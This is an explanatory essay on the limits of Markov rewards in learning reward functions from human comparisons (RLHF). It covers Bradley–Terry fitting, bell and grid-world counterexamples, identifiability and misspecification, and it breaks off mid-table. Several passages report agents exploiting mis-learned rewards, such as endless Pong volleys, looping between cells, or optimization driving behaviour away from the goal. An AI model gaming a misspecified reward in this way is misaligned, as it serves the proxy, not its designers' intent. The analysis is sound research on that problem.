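# How the Expressive Limits of Markov Rewards Affect Learning from Human Preferences

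## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that follows each action. The rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for a robot that should clean a table, and a slightly wrong rule can train the agent to become very good at the wrong behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward function is learned instead of written by hand. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and pick the better clip, and a statistical procedure searches for a reward function that would explain their choices. Roboticists mostly call this approach preference-based reinforcement learning.

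The fitted function is usually a Markov reward, which gives each step a number that depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on anything earlier. The score of a clip is the sum of these numbers. Some goals cannot be expressed as such a sum, and people who compare clips may not be adding anything up. Interpreting the fitted numbers in those cases requires knowing in some detail how the function is fitted.

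### A task with six cells

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. The reward and the agent's choices can depend on the situation only as the state describes it, so a Markov reward cannot use any information about the situation that the state leaves out.

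A grid world is a toy task of this type, a board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Here is a very small one:

| A (start) | B (brick) | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are the moves to neighboring cells. Entering the brick cell B earns −4, and entering any other cell, including the goal, earns −1. The task ends at C.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

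G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With no discounting (γ = 1), the straight route A→B→C has a return of −4 − 1 = −5, and the detour A→D→E→F→C has a return of −4. With γ = 0.9, the returns are −4.9 and about −3.4, so the detour has the higher return in both cases.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Without discounting, the detour policy gives A a value of −4, D −3, E −2 and F −1. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when people judge clips. Entering D and entering F both earn a reward of −1, but D has a lower value because it is three moves from the goal and F is only one.

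### From choices to a policy

In RLHF the designer has no reward function to start from. The procedure that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Others had learned rewards from comparisons before; what Christiano and colleagues added was scale, with deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their system keeps two networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

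1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts segments, stretches of one to two seconds, out of the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare. Pairs of the last sort drop out of the data.
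3. A fitting step adjusts the reward model to match all the choices collected so far.

The fitting step needs a link from rewards to choices. Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the first segment, its partial return, and R₂ for that of the second. Then the probability that the person picks the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Only the difference between the two scores counts, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The procedure then chooses the reward model that minimizes the cross-entropy loss,

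loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)],

where the sum runs over all labeled pairs and (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked the first segment, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose the reward model for the six-cell grid assigns −1 to ordinary cells but only −2 to the brick. A labeler compares A→D→E with A→B→C, two moves each. Their partial returns under the current estimate are −2 and −3, so the predicted probability of choosing A→D→E is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the labeler chooses A→D→E, the pair adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss; choosing A→B→C would add 1.31. Lowering the estimate for the brick to −4 widens the gap between the returns from 1 to 3, which raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05.

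How far the estimate moves depends on how often people disagree. If 95 of 100 labelers take A→D→E, the loss on this pair is lowest at a gap of log(95/5), about 2.9. If all 100 take it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only a penalty on extreme fits will stop it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) points out that if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the fitted reward ranks every compared pair the way the labeler did. This is because each pair must then contribute less than log 2, the loss from a 50/50 prediction.

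Human labels have to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to volleys that went on indefinitely. When labels were collected throughout training, agents in a set of simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, results ranged from better than ordinary training to failing to clear the first level of Qbert.

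Many of these experiments replaced the human labeler with a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward. Because this program is designed to compare partial returns, good results with it show that the fitting and the policy training work, but not that people choose this way. The runs with human labelers are more direct evidence of how people choose. In those runs, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, except on one robotics task, where they did better. The paper attributes that exception to an instruction to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Each robotics result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the paper's authors supplied the labels for two of the tasks.

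### Three assumptions that come apart

This method is now nine years old and is still the default in robotics and control. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, a system that carries preferences over from old robot tasks to new ones, start from the same sum of per-step rewards, the same Bradley–Terry probability and the same loss. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a small network that scores each step separately and calls this the standard architecture. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, describe the per-step model as the most common approach in the field, but argue that human preferences often depend on context over time.

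The recipe depends on three assumptions. They are usually made together, but each can be changed without changing the other two, and recent work includes examples of all three changes.

The reward is a sum of per-step terms, each of which depends only on the current state and action. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as the state. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four screens, and they noted that a network with memory could use the whole sequence. Yuan and colleagues go further, with a model that processes a stretch of recent steps before scoring any of them. Its rewards are therefore history-dependent, but it still adds up the scores and uses the total in the Bradley–Terry formula.

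The model assumes that the person's choice depends only on the partial return of each segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found this assumption in nearly all the influential work they surveyed. They kept the per-step reward and the logistic formula but proposed that people respond to regret instead, which is roughly how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions. A smaller change is to discount later rewards within a segment. Christiano and colleagues did not discount, which they interpreted as treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained an off-road navigation agent in simulation with the help of 350 human-labeled pairs, using a discount factor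 of 0.9 per step. At that rate, a step twenty moves into a clip counts about an eighth as much as the first, so the formula assumes that people give less weight to later events, even if the discount was included as a technical convention.

The model assumes that the probability of a mistaken choice falls along a logistic curve as the gap between the two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues found this too optimistic, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. The correction matters most when a choice strongly contradicts the scores. Choosing the option that scores 10 lower adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula but only about 3 with the correction, so a single mistake can no longer dominate the fit.

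Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, replaced the logistic curve with a Gaussian one. They trained a small quadrotor to fly loops, using an ensemble of networks that gives each step a mean reward and an uncertainty. They still add up the per-step rewards, but they also combine the uncertainties and use the Gaussian curve to turn the difference between the two totals into a probability. Their full method reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained on a hand-designed reward, against 55.2% for the standard recipe, but it also includes an exploration bonus and periodic resets of the weakest network. The new loss alone raised the average score from 239 to 281 over three runs, but their spread was well above 150, so the results are too noisy to attribute much improvement to the Gaussian curve.

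The shape of the noise still affects the fitted rewards. In the example with 100 labelers, the share of dissenters determined the size of the reward gap. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with logistic noise and unlimited data, choice frequencies reveal how much better one segment is than another, whereas choices by labelers who never err reveal only which one is better. The sizes of the fitted rewards therefore partly reflect how often people err, and they are only as accurate as the assumed noise curve.

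Learning a reward function from comparisons also assumes that one fixed reward function underlies the choices. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning expects a given state and action to return the same reward every time, but human preferences drift, even during a long labeling session.

### Inexpressible, unidentifiable, misspecified

A reward function fitted to 350 labels can be wrong because the sample is small. Three other failures remain even with unlimited labels, and each has a different remedy.

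A goal is *inexpressible* when no reward function in the class produces the intended ordering of policies or trajectories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) say that a reward function expresses a task if and only if the values or returns it induces satisfy every constraint the task imposes. Suppose an agent at a door should ring the bell exactly once in two steps, but its state does not record whether the bell has rung. Ringing earns p and waiting earns w. One ring earns more than none only if p + w > 2w, so p must exceed w. One ring earns more than two only if p + w > 2p, so w must exceed p. No values of p and w satisfy both conditions. The goal becomes expressible if the state also records whether the bell has rung.

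Markov rewards can fail to express a preference even when memory is not involved, as a case in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows. Adapted to the grid, the case has two policies that both take the detour and differ only in what they would do on the brick. Neither policy ever reaches the brick, so every Markov reward gives them the same value from the start cell. A designer who wants to rank one above the other cannot do so with a Markov reward.

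A preference model is *unidentifiable* when even unlimited data from it cannot distinguish between reward functions that have different optimal policies. Adding 2 to every reward in the grid changes the reward to +1 for ordinary cells and −2 for the brick. Every two-move segment gains 4, so the differences between segments and the choice probabilities stay the same. But an agent trained on the new rewards does best by moving back and forth between D and E forever, because reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards. Knox and colleagues give the same example with a plain grid in which −1 per step becomes +1. The shift is harmless when all episodes are the same length. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, though they did so because an early ending reveals information about the goal.

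Under the same summed rewards and logistic noise, Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Their theorem is compatible with the result of Knox and colleagues because it allows comparisons between segments of different lengths, including an empty one. Adding 2 to the reward for each step then raises the total for a three-move segment by 6 and for a two-move segment by 4, which changes the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, which is also what labelers usually see. Whether the reward can be identified therefore depends on which comparisons the designer asks for as well as on how people answer. Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same optimal policies.

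A model is *misspecified* when it does not include the process that produced the data. Suppose a labeler's hidden reward is the one in the grid, with the brick at −4, but this person picks A→B→C over A→D→E because the first clip reaches the goal and the second stops halfway. The partial returns are −5 and −2, so under the summed model this choice is a rare slip. If the labeler chooses this way every time, the fitted reward will underestimate the brick's penalty or overestimate the goal's reward. The error is in the assumed link between reward and choice, so better-chosen pairs would not help, even though a reward function can express what the labeler wants.

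Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations. They doubt that any model of human behavior will be free of misspecification, since a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They ask instead whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

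Inexpressibility and misspecification can occur together. For example, someone who wants exactly one ring will produce labels that no per-step reward on that state can match. An observer may find the two failures hard to tell apart. Merk and colleagues had a person label 1,000 pairs of flight clips and compared the choices with a per-step reward that the same person had written by hand for the maneuver. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with the reward 60.7% of the time. They attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are difficult to write as Markov terms. That may be right, but it could also be that a better per-step reward exists and nobody wrote it down, or that the designer judged clips by something other than the reward they contain. We can't tell from the percentage alone which explanation is correct, but a policy trained with a per-step reward model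 fitted to those same 1,000 labels did fly the loop on a real quadrotor.

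## What a per-step reward cannot express

The failure to express "ring the bell exactly once" could be an oddity that careful design avoids. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, formulated in 2004, is the optimistic view that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Several papers have since shown that whether this holds for Markov rewards depends on what counts as a goal and on what the state contains.

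### What counts as a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward Alice provides. In their account a task can take three forms, each with its own test for whether a reward expresses it:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Every policy in the set must have a higher value from the start state than every policy outside it. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest value.
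- *An ordering of policies.* The values from the start state must follow the ordering, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.* The returns must follow the ordering. Labelers in RLHF supply pieces of something similar when they compare segments.

All three can specify more than which policy is best. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever, a distinction that usually matters to a designer.

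Their central result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each form, some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can make either action best or let them tie, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

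### Choices that depend on each other

The counterexample behind the theorem is similar to the bell task. Suppose the bell agent has a clock, so its state distinguishes step 1 from step 2 but still does not record whether the bell has rung. The designer can now choose four rewards: r₁ for ringing and w₁ for waiting at step 1, and r₂ and w₂ for the same actions at step 2.

| Behavior | Wanted? | Return |
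|---|---|---|
| ring, wait | yes | r₁ + w₂ |
| wait, ring | yes | w₁ + r₂ |
| ring, ring | no | r₁ + r₂ |
| wait, wait | no | w₁ + w₂ |

The two wanted returns have the same sum as the two unwanted ones, r₁ + r₂ + w₁ + w₂, so the wanted returns cannot both be higher than both unwanted returns. Discounting multiplies r₂ and w₂ by γ, but the argument still holds. Abel and colleagues call this the exclusive-or task, in which the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They show that a per-step reward cannot express it even if the designer can also choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

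A task with the same flaw is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose some reward ranked all four above every other policy, with "always up" the best. A standard result on policy improvement then implies that "always left" could switch to up in at least one cell without losing value. But the resulting policy goes left in every cell except one, so it is not acceptable and should have had a lower value than "always left".

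More generally, if a Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, any policy in the set can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the set. The two acceptable policies in the exclusive-or task differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state makes either policy unacceptable.

Even when a reward can express a task, it may also express a preference the designer doesn't have. Suppose the bell should ring at least once. A reward of 1 for ringing and 0 for waiting ranks the three acceptable behaviors above "wait, wait". But any reward that does this must make ringing better than waiting at each step, so two rings will always get more reward than one, even if the designer is indifferent between them.

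*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can make all acceptable policies, and only those, optimal. The designer must be able to list the allowed actions for each state separately and accept every policy that keeps to the lists. This rules out "always move in the same direction", because a policy that mixes the moves of two optimal policies is also optimal. It also rules out goals that require randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

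Any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the current state can be the unique optimum of a Markov reward. The designer assigns a reward of 0 to the action the policy would take in each state and −1 to every other action. If a task is defined only by a best policy of this kind, then Markov rewards can express every task.

This guarantee covers only the optimal policy. If the reward in the grid with the fire is −1 for every departure from the intended route, that route is optimal, but walking into the fire ranks above staying at the start. An agent that walks into the fire loses a few points before the episode ends, while one that keeps bumping into a wall at the start loses a point at every step, which adds up to 20 with γ = 0.95. Skalse and Abate therefore treat a task as an ordering of all policies, as do Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification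 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers argue that the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly because training rarely finds the optimal one in complex environments. A designer who could list the right action for every state would also not need reinforcement learning.

### Testing a task

Abel and colleagues provide a procedure that decides whether a given task is expressible in a given environment, and that constructs a suitable reward if there is one. It relies on the fact that value is linear in the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then

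V = Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The policy and the environment determine ρ, so the demand that one policy have a higher value than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards R. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, looks for rewards that satisfy all of them with the largest possible margin. If the largest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs to compare them with their immediate neighbors, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

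The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows moderately with the size of its input. But the input includes the full task, and a complete ordering of the deterministic policies on a grid with 20 cells and four moves would list 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion. The procedure also needs the environment's transition probabilities, and finding a reward for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard if rewards can only be 0 or 1. The procedure is therefore more useful for studying small examples than for designing rewards.

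To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues randomly drew sets of acceptable policies in small environments, testing 200 sets for each data point. The default environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.95. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies could differ in value than when they had to have equal value. The most striking trend was that fewer tasks were expressible as the acceptable policies became less alike, though Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments used.

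The rule about changing one state at a time explains that trend. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. Only 324 of those pairs differ in exactly one state, so at most one pair in ten can be expressed as a set of acceptable policies, whatever the transitions. But people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment shows that many tasks are inexpressible, not how often a designer will want one of them.

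When a reward does exist, an agent can learn well from it. In a second experiment, the task consisted of two policies that kept well clear of the fire on a grid where moves often slip sideways. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two with the constructed reward, but settled on slightly different behavior with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

### Several objectives, risk and reversibility

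Exclusive-or tasks are artificial, and an engineer might never encounter one. Skalse and Abate study three families of goals that people do have, and they give conditions for when a per-step reward can express such goals, instead of single counterexamples.

Suppose a cleaning robot has one reward for the kitchen and another for the bathroom, and the designer wants to rank policies by the lower of their two expected returns. Always cleaning the kitchen gives expected returns of (10, 0), always cleaning the bathroom gives (0, 10), and tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives (5, 5). The coin toss should rank first because its lower return is 5, while the lower return of each other policy is 0. But under any single reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the other two, so no single reward can rank it above both.

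This is an instance of their Theorem 1. If a rule ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ, and some Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ of the original rewards reproduces it too. The proof uses the visit counts ρ again. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie under the rule, so they must have the same expected return under the single reward. All these returns are linear functions of ρ, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do must be a weighted sum of those k, up to a constant. The technical part of the proof shows that the visit counts that policies can produce fill enough of the space for this step. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

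The theorem excludes most other ways of combining objectives, such as giving one reward strict priority over another, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold. The exceptions are cases where the rule has no effect, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Changing the per-step rewards also cannot, in general, make an agent risk-averse about its original return. Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the outcome. With the square root, the sure option scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But a designer cannot generally find new per-step rewards that add up to the square root of the old return. Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate shows that if two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states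 and actions identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is an affine function of the other: a positive multiple of it plus a constant. Such a change leaves the agent's attitude to risk the same.

Suppose that three possible steps earn 0, 0.4 and 1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.5. Taking the middle step forever gives a return of 0.8. The reward sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … gives the same return, because each step counts half as much as the one before and these are the binary digits of 0.8. A second reward function that ranks all sequences identically must preserve this tie, so its reward for the middle step must lie 40% of the way from its lowest reward to its highest. The same argument applies to any other reward between the lowest and the highest.

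With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, a matching sequence always exists. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs this condition, but the theorem cannot hold for every discount factor. With γ = 0.1, a sequence of 0s and 1s returns at most about 0.11 if it starts with 0 and at least 1 if it starts with 1, so none matches the 0.44 returned by repeating the middle step, with its reward of 0.4, forever. Raising that reward to 0.5 leaves the order of all sequences unchanged, but the new return is not an affine function of the old one. This matters little in practice because discount factors are typically 0.9 or higher.

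The phrase "all sequences" is more important, because it includes sequences that the environment cannot produce. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state is reachable by only one path. The state then reveals the whole history, so the designer can write a reward whose return is any function of the old return. They consider this a poor workaround because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may not induce the same behavior in a different environment.

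Their third family concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a robot can satisfy "always be able to return to the start" without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal and represent them with a reward that may depend on the transition probabilities as well as the state and action. In a single known environment, the transition probabilities are fixed, so substituting them gives an ordinary Markov reward, but no single Markov reward works across all environments unless the dependence on the transition probabilities made no difference (Theorem 3).

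Suppose the cellar door in one building locks behind the robot. A penalty for entering the cellar expresses the goal there. In a second building, the attic door locks instead, so the same penalty keeps the robot out of a harmless cellar but doesn't stop it from getting stuck in the attic. Skalse and Abate argue that having to list the irreversible states in advance defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an unknown environment. They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns to estimate how well it could get back from each state and uses that estimate in its reward, but they did not build it.

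Abel and colleagues also found a task that a reward can express in either of two environments, though no single reward can express it in both. The agent should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it; in the second, the effects are reversed. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Rewarding the two actions directly would solve the problem in both environments, so this example is much weaker evidence than the locked doors.

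### When a Markov reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney approach the matter from the opposite direction and ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They start from preferences over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. Four of their five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

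1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a score u for histories whose expected value ranks all lotteries correctly. This already yields a reward, because the designer can pay the agent at each step for the increase in u. But that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence. In terms of the score, it requires that placing the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to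 1:

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with a score of zero, this becomes u(t, A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A). The score of a history is the score of its first step plus the discounted score of the rest, which is what a Markov reward produces. The converse also holds, so the five axioms are necessary and sufficient. They allow the discount to vary from step to step, whereas Abel et al. and Skalse and Abate use a fixed discount.

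*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses a closely related axiom that is easier to judge by intuition. Under this axiom, called memorylessness, the past never changes which continuation is better, except after events that make everything later irrelevant. The bell task violates it because waiting is better after a ring, while ringing is better after a wait. The difference between the two continuations would have to change sign, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. Bowling and colleagues accordingly classify the exclusive-or task as a violation of the fifth axiom.

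Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, violates an assumption made before the axioms. Bowling and colleagues derive preferences between policies from the histories the policies produce, so policies that produce the same histories are equally good. The coin-tossing cleaner violates independence. Cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning only the bathroom are equally bad under the worst-case rule, so independence requires a mixture of the two to be just as bad, but the designer considers it better. Strict priorities violate continuity, and dropping that axiom leads to rewards that are lists of numbers in order of priority.

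### What the state has to contain

When a goal violates the fifth axiom, the designer can keep the goal and add the relevant part of the past to the state. Recording whether the bell has rung fixes the bell task, and recording the last move fixes "always the same direction", since the designer can then penalize turns. The square root of a return also becomes a sum of Markov rewards if the state includes the return so far and the time step. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives a general construction of this type, which according to Bowling and colleagues resolves the exclusive-or example.

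The idea of adding history to the state is much older. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. They describe such rewards in a logic of past events and give an algorithm that automatically adds the necessary history to the state. Reward machines serve the same purpose with a small automaton whose current state summarizes the task so far. *RM-VLM* (2026) states formally that a reward that depends on the history of environment states becomes Markov over pairs of an environment state and a machine state.

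A larger problem is how quickly the state space grows when states must record history. If ten different bells must each ring exactly once, the agent needs to know which have rung, and every original state becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Bacchus and colleagues note that finding a compact augmentation by hand takes considerable cleverness. Abel and colleagues give the growth of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including reward machines and temporal logic, and concluded that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

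Adding memory to the state does not fix every failure. The coin-tossing cleaner stays inexpressible however much the state records, because a mixture's expected score always lies between those of its parts. Bowling and colleagues discuss risk with an example that shows both kinds of failure when variance is penalized. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, making the total always 1. A Markov reward can make this plan optimal if the state records the first reward. It still cannot reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because with a penalty of 3, an even chance of a total of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is below both a sure 0 and a sure 2.

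The designer also has to decide whether to enlarge the reward's state, the agent's state, or both. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on things only the designer observes. A reward function that uses the whole history can reward ringing exactly once, even if the agent has neither a clock nor a memory. Such an agent can do no better than ring with probability ½ at each step, which succeeds half the time. The reward is then correct, and the remaining failures come from the limited information available to the policy.

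None of these authors disputes the others' theorems, and whether the exclusive-or task refutes the reward hypothesis depends largely on how one defines a goal. The hypothesis is false for Markov rewards if any ordering of policies counts as a goal, but true if goals are preferences over histories that obey the five axioms. Abel and Ho, who both worked on the 2021 paper, describe the link between policies and histories in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* as natural but one choice among several. The disagreement over unreachable states matters no more in practice than this one. A designer might care what the agent would do on the brick because wind could push it there, but then the brick is reachable and a Markov reward can express the preference.

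The choice of state matters in practice because an engineer fixes a reward model's inputs before anyone labels a clip, and so has to guess which facts about the past people will care about. A theorist can always add the missing bit after seeing the counterexample. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, labelers could respond to events that the reward model could not use because they happened before the last four screens. Skalse and Abate conclude that the usual Markov reward model will be misspecified in many situations.

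## What the fit returns when the goal cannot be expressed

When no Markov reward expresses a task, the linear program of Abel and colleagues returns no reward function. The fitting step in RLHF still returns one, the function with the lowest loss it finds, even if the labelers' goal was inexpressible. That function may predict the labels badly, predict them perfectly but still lead to wrong choices, or work only in the environment where the designer collected the labels.

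### Labels that contradict each other

Suppose labelers always prefer clips in which the bell agent with a clock rings exactly once. No per-step reward can match all their choices, because the agent's state at step 2 does not record whether it rang at step 1.

To see what the fit does with such labels, write x for the reward for ringing at step 1 minus the reward for waiting there, and y for the same difference at step 2. The Bradley–Terry model gives the labelers' four choices these probabilities:

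| Chosen clip | Rejected clip | Predicted probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| ring, wait | ring, ring | 1 / (1 + exp(y)) |
| wait, ring | ring, ring | 1 / (1 + exp(x)) |
| ring, wait | wait, wait | 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) |
| wait, ring | wait, wait | 1 / (1 + exp(−y)) |

Raising x or y makes the model better at predicting that one ring beats none, and worse at predicting that one ring beats two. If all four pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest at x = y = 0. The fitted reward is then constant, every prediction is 50%, and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) per pair, so a designer would notice that the model does no better than chance.

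Suppose that comparisons with "ring, ring" are three times as common as comparisons with "wait, wait", perhaps because the agent rang a lot early in training. When two clips differ only at step 1, the clip with the ring at that step now loses three times out of four. The loss is lowest when the model gives that clip a 3/4 probability of losing, so x = −log 3, or about −1.1. The same calculation gives y = −log 3.

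This model predicts 75% of the labels correctly, with a mean loss of about 0.56, so it looks like a reasonable fit to slightly noisy data. But it gives a total score of 0 to never ringing, −1.1 to ringing once and −2.2 to ringing twice. The only optimal policy is therefore never to ring, even though "wait, wait" lost every comparison in which it appeared. Brown and colleagues' rule that a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct ranking of every compared pair does not apply here, because it concerns the total loss, not the mean, and the total over eight comparisons in these proportions is about 4.5.

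Optimizing this reward makes the agent worse than an untrained one. An untrained agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to ring will ring exactly once in half of its runs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models RLHF as a reweighting that multiplies the starting probability of each output by an exponential function of its reward. With the scores above, this reweighting reduces the share of runs with exactly one ring from 50% to 37.5%. Doubling the scores, which is equivalent to optimizing harder, reduces it to 18%, and full optimization reduces it to zero. Gans argues more generally that RLHF can amplify the damage when the learned reward is misaligned with true quality.

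### Why the fit depends on the sampled pairs

With unlimited labels, minimizing the cross-entropy loss selects the reward function whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each pair, this divergence is the average extra loss per label compared with predicting the true probabilities. The fit averages it over pairs, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

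If some reward function predicts every pair correctly, its extra loss is zero under any weighting, so it remains a best fit whichever pairs the designer chooses. That choice still affects how quickly the fit reaches this reward function and whether others fit equally well. If no reward function predicts every pair correctly, the weights determine which errors add least to the loss.

For summed rewards, the derivative of the loss is zero when the model correctly predicts how often each kind of step appears in the chosen clips. In the bell task, the fitted model therefore matches how often a ring at step 2 wins overall, but it cannot match how that frequency depends on step 1.

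Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a similar property for models that give each language-model response its own score. If both responses in a pair come from the same sampling distribution, the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against that distribution. They also prove that when the fit cannot reproduce all the preferences, fitting to some other distribution over the same responses would change the reward differences, so even with infinite data there is no single best reward function for such preferences.

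In the bell task, changing the sampling can make opposite behaviors optimal. In each row below, the comparisons in the first column are three times as common as the others:

| Most common comparisons | x | y | Optimal behavior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with "ring, ring" | −1.1 | −1.1 | never ring | 75% |
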